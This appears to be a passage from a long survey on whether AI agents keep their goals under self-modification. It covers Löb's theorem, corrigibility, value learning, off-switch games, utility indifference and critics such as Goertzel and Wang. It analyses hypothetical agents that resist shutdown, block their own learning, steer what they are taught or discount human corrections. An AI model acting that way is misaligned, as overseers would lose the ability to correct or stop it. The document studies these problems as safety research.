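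Engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI might also use it before making a dangerous change to itself, which is why researchers at MIRI studied agents that act on proofs.

### Approving a successor without knowing what it will do

An agent that can work out everything its successor will do is already as clever as the successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a cleverer successor must therefore rely on general reasons for trusting it.

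The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in this position. The LessWrong article *Vingean reflection* explains that they could not foresee its moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov. But they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe that it would try to win and reason effectively about how.

The usual expected-utility calculation doesn't allow for an agent that cannot fully predict its successor. To score a plan, a standard maximiser works out everything that would follow from it, including every action of any successor the plan would create. Fallenstein and Soares make this criticism in a 2015 paper, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), on "Vingean reflection", their term for reasoning about one's own more intelligent successors. Proofs looked more promising because they can cover a whole class of actions without listing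 them.

### The Löbian obstacle

In their 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent that bases its actions on proofs could approve a successor that does the same. Agents "tile" if each one passes on its important properties to the next.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that it serves the agent's goal. The agent considers building a faster successor that uses the same axioms and obeys the same rule. It cannot list the successor's future actions, but it knows that the successor will prove each one safe before taking it. To approve the successor, the agent also needs the principle that if their shared axioms prove an action safe, the action really is safe.

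Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s, shows that a system can prove "if this system can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X, even though the statement seems harmless to anyone who trusts the axioms. To see why, take any plan, P, and let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then P is safe". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referential sentences.

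1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent's axioms are strong enough to confirm that this proof exists. Combining that fact with S gives a proof that P is safe.
2. The agent accepts that whatever its axioms prove safe is safe. So if S has a proof, P is safe.
3. Step 2 has just established S, so S does have a proof.
4. It follows from S that P is safe.

These steps use no information about P, so the same argument would "prove" that blowing up the laboratory is safe, or that 1 equals 2. An agent that trusts its own proofs in general can prove anything, so its proofs are worthless as a safeguard. An agent can still approve particular actions by proving them safe itself, but then it must know in advance what the successor will do.

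An agent can avoid the paradox by building a successor with weaker axioms. Level 0 is ordinary arithmetic. Level 1 adds the axiom that everything level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same axiom about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 100 can trust a successor at level 99, which can trust one at level 98. After a hundred generations, the agent is at level 0, and there is no lower level for its successor. The designers could start at level one billion instead, but each successor would still be able to prove less than its parent, even if it was faster and knew more about the world. Self-improvement would then steadily weaken the reasoning that keeps the agent safe.

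### Attempts to avoid the obstacle

Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in simple logical models, but found many of the same difficulties in early systems that reason with probabilities. Later work has been more hopeful about probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for it. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not modify that later self given the chance.

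The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. One version of the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. If results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it, this agent gains nothing from self-modification, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. The proof takes only a few lines, but it leaves out the hard part of the problem, because an agent that settles all its actions in advance never has to trust a later self whose choices it does not know.

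Another version chooses one response at a time, which can leave it with a worse result. Suppose experimenters ask it twice to press a green or a red button, and erase its memory in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, it will press red. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so Demski and colleagues have to assume that such cases do not arise.

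With that assumption and several others, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it knows only that its later choices will follow the same procedure. They also assume that each modification changes a single response and cannot force further modifications, which excludes the long chains of changes that worried Yudkowsky. Finally, they assume that the agent knows how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is, like knowing the value of a chess move before finding the move. Demski and colleagues call this last assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Like Hibbard's proof, theirs leaves the problem of ties open.

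*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption that the agent knows the value of its later choices. If the agent's estimate of that value is wrong by at most ε, no modification will look more than ε better than making no change. The error does not grow during the proof, but it must shrink towards zero as the agent learns, or it will remain an obstacle.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces complete certainty with the weaker requirement that a successor be approximately trustworthy for a limited period. This avoids Löb's theorem, but the agent has to renew its trust at the end of each period, and small risks can add up over many periods.

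Löb's theorem also does not account for proof length. A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length, so the proof in step 4 might be too long for it to find. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of the unwanted conclusion can be, given a proof of self-trust of a certain length. An answer could help designers work out when an agent's trust in its own proofs becomes dangerous.

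A narrower approach is to require a proof that each change preserves a particular property, such as never deleting certain files. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and large language models makes this worth trying with systems that inspect and modify themselves. A fixed checker could examine these proofs one by one without endorsing everything a successor might prove. But it could not judge every change correctly, because Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given nontrivial behavioural property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies similar limits on judging a proposed modification by comparing it with the original agent. A checker can stay safe by rejecting whatever it cannot verify, but it will then reject some good changes, as the Gödel machine does.

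These results may matter less for AIs that do not reason by proof. People make useful predictions about their own future behaviour without proving that their reasoning is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but defend proof-based agents as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors. The Löbian obstacle rules out one kind of guarantee, which does not mean that goals will drift. An agent without that guarantee must either reject some changes or accept some risk.

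### How small errors of choice can grow

The harm from accepting a little risk depends on what the agent gets wrong. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) revisit the 2016 model with agents that have small imperfections. They find that one kind of imperfection can do increasing damage over time.

An agent chooses imperfectly when it accepts options slightly worse than the best. Suppose the chess agent has a discount factor of 0.9, so that no future can be worth more than 10, and accepts any option worth within 0.01 of the best. It considers a successor that will play perfectly for 66 steps and then lose every game forever. At step 67, the loss would be worth up to 10, but discounting reduces it to at most 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, at the time of the choice. The agent therefore accepts the successor.

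An agent that could not modify itself would arrive at step 67 with the same standards as before, and the choices it made there could cost at most another 0.01. The self-modifying agent has by then become the successor it approved. In general, if the agent's initial choice is within ε of the best, the expected loss at step t can be as large as

min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1/(1 − γ) )

The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the most the agent could lose. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of the same relative size, a total loss takes nearly 700 steps in the worst case.

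Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always choose the action they judge best but are wrong about something else. The table applies the paper's formulas to some small errors.

| Imperfection | Example | Upper limit on the loss | Does the limit grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | Accepts options worth up to 0.01 less than the best | 0.01 at first, about 1 by step 45 and all 10 by step 67 | Yes, exponentially |
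| Inaccurate utility function | Each step's score is wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.2 out of 10 | No |
| Inaccurate beliefs | Probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 out of 10 | No |
| Too much impatience | Uses a discount factor of 0.9 when its makers want 0.99 | About 87 out of 100 | No |

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function does not get worse, because it chooses perfectly by that function and so never adopts a successor that would serve the function less well. The last row shows that a loss can be constant and still enormous. An agent with several imperfections can deteriorate exponentially if one of them is imperfect choice.

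These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They also treat lost value as a measure of misalignment, although an agent might lose value through incompetence while its goal stayed the same. The early choice loses almost no value by the agent's own discounted calculation, but the deterioration matters to makers who care about the distant future and introduced discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable. They would have built an agent that has little reason to protect its goal beyond the next few dozen steps.

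### When self-improvement damages learning

The 2020 model limits how wrong the agent's beliefs can be. A self-modifying agent might exceed such a limit, because it can also change how it learns. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when an agent that keeps editing its own learning methods can still learn reliably from limited data.

In one of their examples, a program learns to sort numbers into two groups by fitting a polynomial, a formula built from powers of the number. The program can add a higher power whenever this raises its utility, for instance by improving its fit to the examples it has seen. With ten different numbers and powers up to the ninth, it can reproduce all 1,024 ways of sorting them. A perfect fit then gives no evidence of how to sort an eleventh number, because the program would have fitted random labels equally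 well.

The VC dimension of a family of models, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of examples the family can sort in every possible way. In the polynomial example, it is one more than the highest power allowed. In distribution-free learning, a learner given enough examples will very probably do almost as well as the best model available to it, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on the distribution they are drawn from. According to Wang and colleagues, self-modification preserves this guarantee if and only if all the models the agent could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension.

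A limit on capacity has to apply to all the models the agent could reach under its rule for accepting edits, not just to each version of the agent separately. A family that contains only one model has a capacity of zero, but an agent that can move freely among all such families can reach every possible model.

Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule to keep an agent within the limit. The first gate requires an edit to lower the error rate on validation data, which are examples not used for learning. The rate must fall by at least a chosen margin plus twice the possible measurement error, since the scores before and after the edit could both be wrong. If each measurement could be off by 3 percentage points and the margin is 2, the error rate must fall by at least 8 points. The second gate requires the edited system to stay within a family of models whose capacity the designers capped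 in advance.

With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error rate by at least the margin, which limits the number of edits. For example, if an agent starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the best model in the capped family has a rate of 10 per cent, and the margin is 2 points, the agent can make at most ten edits.

The proofs assume that the examples come independently from one fixed source. An agent that acts in the world changes what it will later observe, so its data would often break this assumption. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn much better than worst-case theory predicts. Exceeding the limit removes a guarantee but does not mean that learning will fail. They prove that an agent whose utility function directly rewards extra capacity would keep expanding until it lost the guarantee. For other utility functions, they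 show only that this could happen if nothing enforces a cap.

The rule also offers no protection if the agent can rewrite it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gates must be impossible to change, enforced from outside, or subject to a further gate of the same kind. The last option creates a regress, which they do not claim to have solved. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, find the same weakness in systems built around language models. If such a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may mean only that the system is now measuring something different.

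An agent could become a poor learner while keeping its utility function intact. But a poor learner is also poor at predicting what its next change will do, the ability that protected the realistic agent's goal. It may also be harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and edits itself so that the corrections count for less and less. Its work might keep improving, so tests of its current behaviour could easily miss the change.

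### When the same goal comes to mean something else

Even an agent that makes no mistakes in its edits could lose its goal by learning something new about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its model of the world may not mention them at all. The utility function's code is unchanged, but it refers to things the agent's new model does not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, since an ontology is an account of what exists.

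The agent has to translate its goal into its new model before it can pursue that goal. De Blanc's method searches for the translation under which the old and new models agree as closely as possible. If the agent translates a situation from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by using the new model directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

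He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to be at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and divided the new middle place almost equally between the two old inner places. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

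The translation would work less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same translation would give a value of 1 to the fourth of the five places and about 0.5 to the third, so the agent would go to the fourth place instead of the third. It is hard to say whether this is the same goal, because "third from the left" and "next to the right-hand end" described the same place in the old corridor but describe different places in the new one.

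De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The search also found several translations that small adjustments could not improve, so an agent's new goal might depend on where its search started. He suggests that programmers could specify a family of possible world models and have the goal translated into all of them before switching the agent on. That would let them inspect the translations, but only for models they had thought to include.

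Defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, as the 2016 theorems do, avoids the crisis because the possible observations stay the same when the agent's theory of the world changes. But such an agent may prefer to tamper with its sensors, as in the delusion box, and its makers usually want something to happen in the outside world. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI meant to produce as much diamond as possible. Even if its makers precisely define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, someone still has to specify how to find that arrangement in whatever model the AI eventually learns.

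People face the same problem when their picture of the world changes. De Blanc suggests studying how they reinterpret their values, since an AI meant to serve those values would need to reinterpret them in a similar way.

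## Goal systems designed to be corrected

A realistic agent, one that judges the future by its present goal, will protect that goal even if the goal is wrong. A guarantee that an agent will keep its goal is therefore useful only if the goal is right. For this reason, several researchers have tried to design goal systems so that the agent finds correction useful or at least has no reason to prevent it.

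### Learning what to value

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent called a value learner. Instead of one utility function, it has a set of candidates. It gives each a probability of being the correct one, and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the value of an action a as

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u P(u is correct | w) × u(w)

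Here e is the evidence so far, w is a possible future, and u is a candidate utility function. The agent scores each possible future by what it would believe about its goals in that future.

The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Suppose the drone doesn't know which the owner would prefer but expects to find out on the way. It should score each possible future by the preference it would have discovered in that future, which may differ from its best guess at take-off.

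This agent can come to pursue something completely different. But its makers choose the candidate goals, their starting probabilities and the rule for what counts as evidence, and ordinary learning changes none of these. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics has the same structure. The question of stability therefore applies to the rule for learning the goal rather than to the goal itself.

An error in that rule can be as hard to correct as an error in a hard-coded goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine an AI that is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and has to learn what satisfies them. Its programmers assume that they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The AI is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would still resist being turned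 off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is what matters.

### Why the agent asks, and when it stops

When the learning rule is sound, uncertainty gives an agent a reason to consult people, as it did for Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. Suppose an agent gives goal A a probability of 70 per cent and goal B 30 per cent. Acting on the right goal is worth 1 and acting on the wrong one is worth −5. If it acts on A at once, it can expect

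0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8

Acting on B would be even worse, at −3.2. If asking subtracts 0.1 and always produces the right answer, asking first yields 0.9, so the agent asks.

Now suppose that further evidence raises its confidence in A to 99 per cent. Acting at once is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0.94

This is more than 0.9, so the agent stops asking. The threshold for stopping is about 98.3 per cent confidence. A smaller penalty for asking would raise this threshold. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent would keep asking until it was about 99.8 per cent confident.

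The agent is still as cooperative as before, but it has concluded that an answer is no longer worth the trouble of asking. If its confidence is justified, it is right, but that confidence may come from a mistake in how it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes the hope that a corrigible machine will submit to reprogramming until its makers get it right, perhaps after 10,000 tries. For that to work, the machine must keep deferring until its makers have fixed their mistakes. But an agent that has learned all it expects to learn from people has no further reason to defer to them, a problem called "fully updated deference".

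The same reasoning applies to an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent that is unsure of its objective has an incentive to keep its switch working, because a person's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would have been bad. The result holds only if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the person's decisions are reasonably rational.

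Both conditions matter in the example. Suppose that being off is worth 0, that the agent is about to act on A, and that people switch it off in 90 per cent of cases where A is wrong and, by mistake, in 10 per cent of cases where A is right.

| Confidence in A before anyone uses the switch | Confidence afterwards | Expected value of carrying on | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | −3.8 | To shut down |
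| 99% | 92% | 0.5 | To carry on |

The confident agent gives the signal some weight, but not enough to make it stop. In Yudkowsky's 2001 calculation, a single objection overturned a confident belief because the AI thought its programmers almost never objected to a Friendly action. An agent that has seen people make mistakes will give their objections less weight. It also has less reason to value the switch if it can get the same information elsewhere.

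Milli and colleagues, whose work *The Veto Variable* also discusses, argue that some disobedience is desirable. When people are not perfectly rational, an agent that infers their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows instructions literally. Everitt, Lea and Hutter report a debate about whether ignoring a shutdown command in such cases is a feature or a bug. It is a feature if the agent understands people's preferences correctly. But developers need an off switch mainly for cases where the agent has misunderstood those preferences, and the agent can't rely on its own confidence to tell whether it has.

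An agent that shares people's goals won't necessarily defer to them either. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to agents with private information and found that even an aligned agent may resist shutdown. If it knows something the person doesn't, it may expect the person to switch it off when continuing would be better for both.

### Learners that avoid or steer their lessons

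An agent may also interfere with the learning itself. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that gives high ratings to outcomes full of animatronic figures imitating happy people. The system predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. It may therefore remove its own learning mechanism if it can, because its current ratings favor the outcome with more figures.

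Everitt and colleagues credit Soares with this point and apply it to their realistic agent. If learning overwrites the agent's utility function, the agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. The same reasoning that leads an agent to protect a good goal from accidental changes would, in this case, lead it to protect a rough initial goal from improvement.

Armstrong shows how easily designers could make this mistake even when the agent assigns a probability to each goal. In his example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, an agent is equally unsure whether it should produce cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each unit of the right thing is worth 1. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will cause three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. It scores these outcomes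 by its present half-and-half values, as 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1, so it doesn't ask. The agent wrongly uses its present doubts to score choices it would make after learning which goal was right.

Dewey's rule, as Armstrong states it, avoids this error by scoring each future by what the agent would believe in it. With the same numbers, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But the agent's score now depends on its later beliefs, so it has a reason to influence them.

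Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and can still expect 1.5 from three deaths, so it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to make sure that somebody confirmed its preference. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. The hedonistic agent of the 2016 proofs could install an easy goal directly, whereas this agent has to reach one by controlling what it learns.

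The agent can do this because its beliefs about value don't follow the ordinary rules for beliefs about facts. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something should already be convinced. Armstrong proposes a similar requirement for values, "conservation of expected ethics":

E[P(u is correct) after action a] = P(u is correct) now

An honest question with two equally likely answers satisfies this condition. The answer will move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the average is still 0.5. A question certain to produce the answer "cake" doesn't satisfy it, because the agent should already have raised that probability to 1.

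Armstrong then finds a case that this requirement misses. The agent can make three of the easier option or one of the harder option, but doesn't yet know which is which. It plans to make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. Someone then offers to tell it that the harder option is the moral one. If it knew that, it would make one of the harder option, worth 1, so it would rather not hear. The probability that cake is right is 0.5 throughout, so the equation holds. To exclude this case, the equation must also hold conditional on every fact the agent might learn, such as "cake is easy".

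An agent that satisfied the stronger condition would gain nothing from influencing what it is taught. Armstrong didn't know how to build one in general, and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful. A more practical protection is to let the agent compare several sources of information about its reward, which, according to Everitt, Lea and Hutter, greatly reduces the incentive to corrupt any one of them. Even a perfect value learner would seek information about values only when it expected this to improve its decisions, so it would still stop asking at 98.3 per cent in the example above.

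### The conditions for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and their co-authors begin with the behaviour they want and ask what goal would produce it. A corrigible agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the damage. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

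To make the problem manageable, they study an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may be flawed, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two into a function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
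4. It builds successors and subagents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Thorstad prefers a narrower version that requires obedience only in specified circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to shut it down.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down is not enough to satisfy all five. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The agent could change that chance, but the effort would reduce the value of its work to 9.

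| Reward for shutting down | Leave the chance at 20% | Reduce it to zero | Raise it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | **9** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | **18.9** |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent tries to keep people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent tries to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers. The agent has no reason to interfere only when the reward is close to the value it expects from continuing its normal work. Soares and colleagues point out that no fixed reward will stay close to that value for long, since an agent that won the lottery, for example, would expect far more from continuing than it did before.

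They also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods that the definition of deception missed. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather design the toaster so that it doesn't overheat.

### Utility indifference and its flaws

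Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the reward for shutdown continually so that it always matches the value of carrying on. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if somebody does

where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected from continuing its work. The second cancels whatever it expects to gain or lose from U_S. Before anyone presses the button, the agent expects the same total utility whether or not someone presses it, so it won't sacrifice any utility to change the probability of a press. Once someone presses it, f(a) is fixed and only U_S can affect the agent's choice, so it shuts down.

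Indifference changes the agent's values without giving it a false belief. The agent knows that the button works but plans as if nobody will press it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter note that indifference is in a certain sense equivalent to ignorance, and that designers have used indifference to build learning programs that don't learn to avoid interruption.

The known flaw is that the agent has no incentive to ensure that shutdown will work. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machines obey shutdown commands would reduce the value of its work from 10 to 9.9, and U_S assigns −1,000 to a shutdown in which the machines keep running and 0 to a safe one. The agent still leaves the safeguard out, because f(a) rises to 1,010 and cancels the penalty. Its expected utility is 10 without the safeguard and 9.9 with it, whether or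 not anyone presses the button. The agent therefore fails the fourth condition, and it would be just as indifferent when rewriting its own code.

A second problem comes from planning as if nobody will press the button. Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it expects 10. The arm doesn't change the coin, but the agent prefers to build it, which breaks the third condition. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. They are less hopeful about the successor problem, which follows from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent.

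Armstrong also extends indifference from shutdown to changes of goal. When an agent with utility function u receives an authorised signal to adopt v, its new utility becomes

v − E[v | the change happens] + E[u | the change doesn't happen]

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The agent pursues u alone until the change and v alone afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or blocking it. This would allow an owner to turn a chess robot into a checkers robot without resistance. But until the change, the robot would give up any number of future games of checkers for one more win at chess. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires this, though it may be undesirable.

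### Formal work since 2025

The newer proposals are meant to keep an agent deferential however confident it becomes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with an impossibility result for environments where shutdown brings zero reward forever, the agent can tamper with its reward, and the reward function gives positive scores to some catastrophes. No single reward function that an agent maximises over time can meet all five conditions across all such environments.

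His alternative gives the agent five separate scores in order of priority: waiting for a human decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights ensure that doing better on the task can't make up for failing to defer. For example, if the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 0.01, it can change the total by at most 0.2. Waiting scores 1 and not waiting scores −1, so with a weight of 1, that choice changes the total by 2. The agent therefore waits even if it is certain that it knows best, and private information doesn't weaken its reason to wait.

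In the one-step game, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch and tells the truth. He extends the approach to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, and bounds the probability of failure if the agent learns each score accurately enough and plans nearly optimally. The agent is still maximising a weighted total that somebody specified, but deference is now part of what it values, so it doesn't need to be in doubt to defer. Nayebi regards learning the scores accurately as an ordinary machine learning problem. It may be harder than that, because a learned measure of truthfulness could have the same gaps that Soares and colleagues expected an agent to find in a definition of deception.

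*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates the task from shutdown. It models a robot that acts on the preferences a person signals to it, including whether the person wants it switched off. Preferences about the task must not depend on preferences about shutdown, or vice versa. Under a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one. This is a stricter form of the priority that Nayebi creates with weights.

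*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a different method, which can make nearly any existing goal corrigible. The method first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so that it has no reason to prevent them by other means. The agent then predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused all updates. It receives that prediction as its reward immediately, before it carries out the action, plus a small bonus if it accepts updates. Its only goal is to maximize this immediate reward.

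In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can take a detour to a button that disables such requests. The numbers, including a bonus of 0.1, are illustrative.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse requests | **10** | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept requests | 5 | **10.1** |
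| Take the detour and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The original agent refuses to shut down, and would take the detour if it couldn't refuse. The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request on the way. It still makes good long-term choices because the predictions account for the long term, but it has no incentive to preserve its goal.

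Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before the first update request. The proof requires that the original goal assign no value to the agent's own goals, and that the world respond only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. Hudson expects violations of the second assumption to favour corrigible agents, since people would be more willing to cooperate with them.

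The method also addresses the successor problem, which indifference failed to solve. An extended version penalises creating any agent that isn't corrigible, with a penalty larger than any possible gain in performance. But the proof assumes that designers know which actions create such agents, and Hudson doesn't offer a full definition. An agent could also block updates as an unintended side effect of its work, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

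Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can obey every shutdown command and still do more harm than good. His design guarantees a benefit on average only if shutdown is safe and the overseer always shuts the agent down when letting it continue would be worse. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible, although checks over a limited period are possible. Even without an attacker, an agent that accepts updates will accept bad ones. Hudson warns that someone could use an authorised channel to replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests, so the outcome also depends on who controls that channel.

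## Criticism that intelligent minds do not have a separate, fixed goal

An agent designed to accept correction still has a central goal, or a rule for learning one, that the rest of the agent serves. Several people trying to build general AI objected that a real mind would have no such part, and some philosophers and safety researchers later made similar objections. If they are right, the theorems about goal preservation may be correct but describe a kind of mind that nobody is likely to build.

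### Goertzel on values that drift

Ben Goertzel, who had already doubted that anyone could predict the stability of a goal system from first principles, returned to the subject in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). Commenters had told him that his own project, OpenCog, would kill everyone if it succeeded. The "Scary Idea" is that anybody who builds an advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) without something like a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel couldn't find a clear written argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard people around the Institute say:

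1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon diverge into something with little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it started from a provably friendly design, the result would probably not respect people's right to exist.

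He found the first claim plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which he saw as a sign that they are robust. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who judge that the changes went well hold the changed values themselves.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would stay close to its initial goal. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow such a proof, but it would need far too much computing power. He thought a system that became highly intelligent with realistic resources would have to be partly unpredictable. He proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their ethics by experiment before deciding whether to go further.

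*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) discusses a superintelligence whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, thought it would keep this goal, for the reasons Omohundro gave. Goertzel suspected that no such machine could exist. He argued that working out every action from an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so a real mind must leave much of its behaviour to habits and other processes that it never checks against the goal. These processes respond to the mind's surroundings, and over time they could move it away from some goals and towards others.

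He expected minds to drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal because it is "stupid". He tentatively defined a stupid goal as one that an intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could change its top-level goals in response to experience. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, and said that his opponents had none either to show that the machine they feared was possible.

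A mind with limited time plausibly acts mostly from habit, but this is no reason to expect it to develop goals that people would like. Acquiring resources, for example, is useful in almost every situation, so experience could easily reinforce the habit until it became a goal. A mind with that goal would not be stupid by Goertzel's definition, but it could be very dangerous.

Goertzel's argument about the random mind was stronger. He pointed out that nobody was proposing to build one. His plan was to give an AGI a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, and then raise it carefully. The odds for minds in general are a poor guide to a mind that people select and train, or to what it would pursue after rewriting itself several times.

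### Wang on education instead of design

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, went further than Goertzel. Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, disagreed first about what intelligence is. Wang defines it as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. An adaptive system uses its beliefs to derive new goals from existing ones, and the new goals need not follow logically from the old ones. The goals it actively pursues therefore keep changing with its experience, and those its makers gave it may stop dominating its decisions.

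Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would adapt, but thought it would protect its final goals. He gave the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to play through Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes. Observers could be confident of the result without being able to predict the moves, as with Deep Blue.

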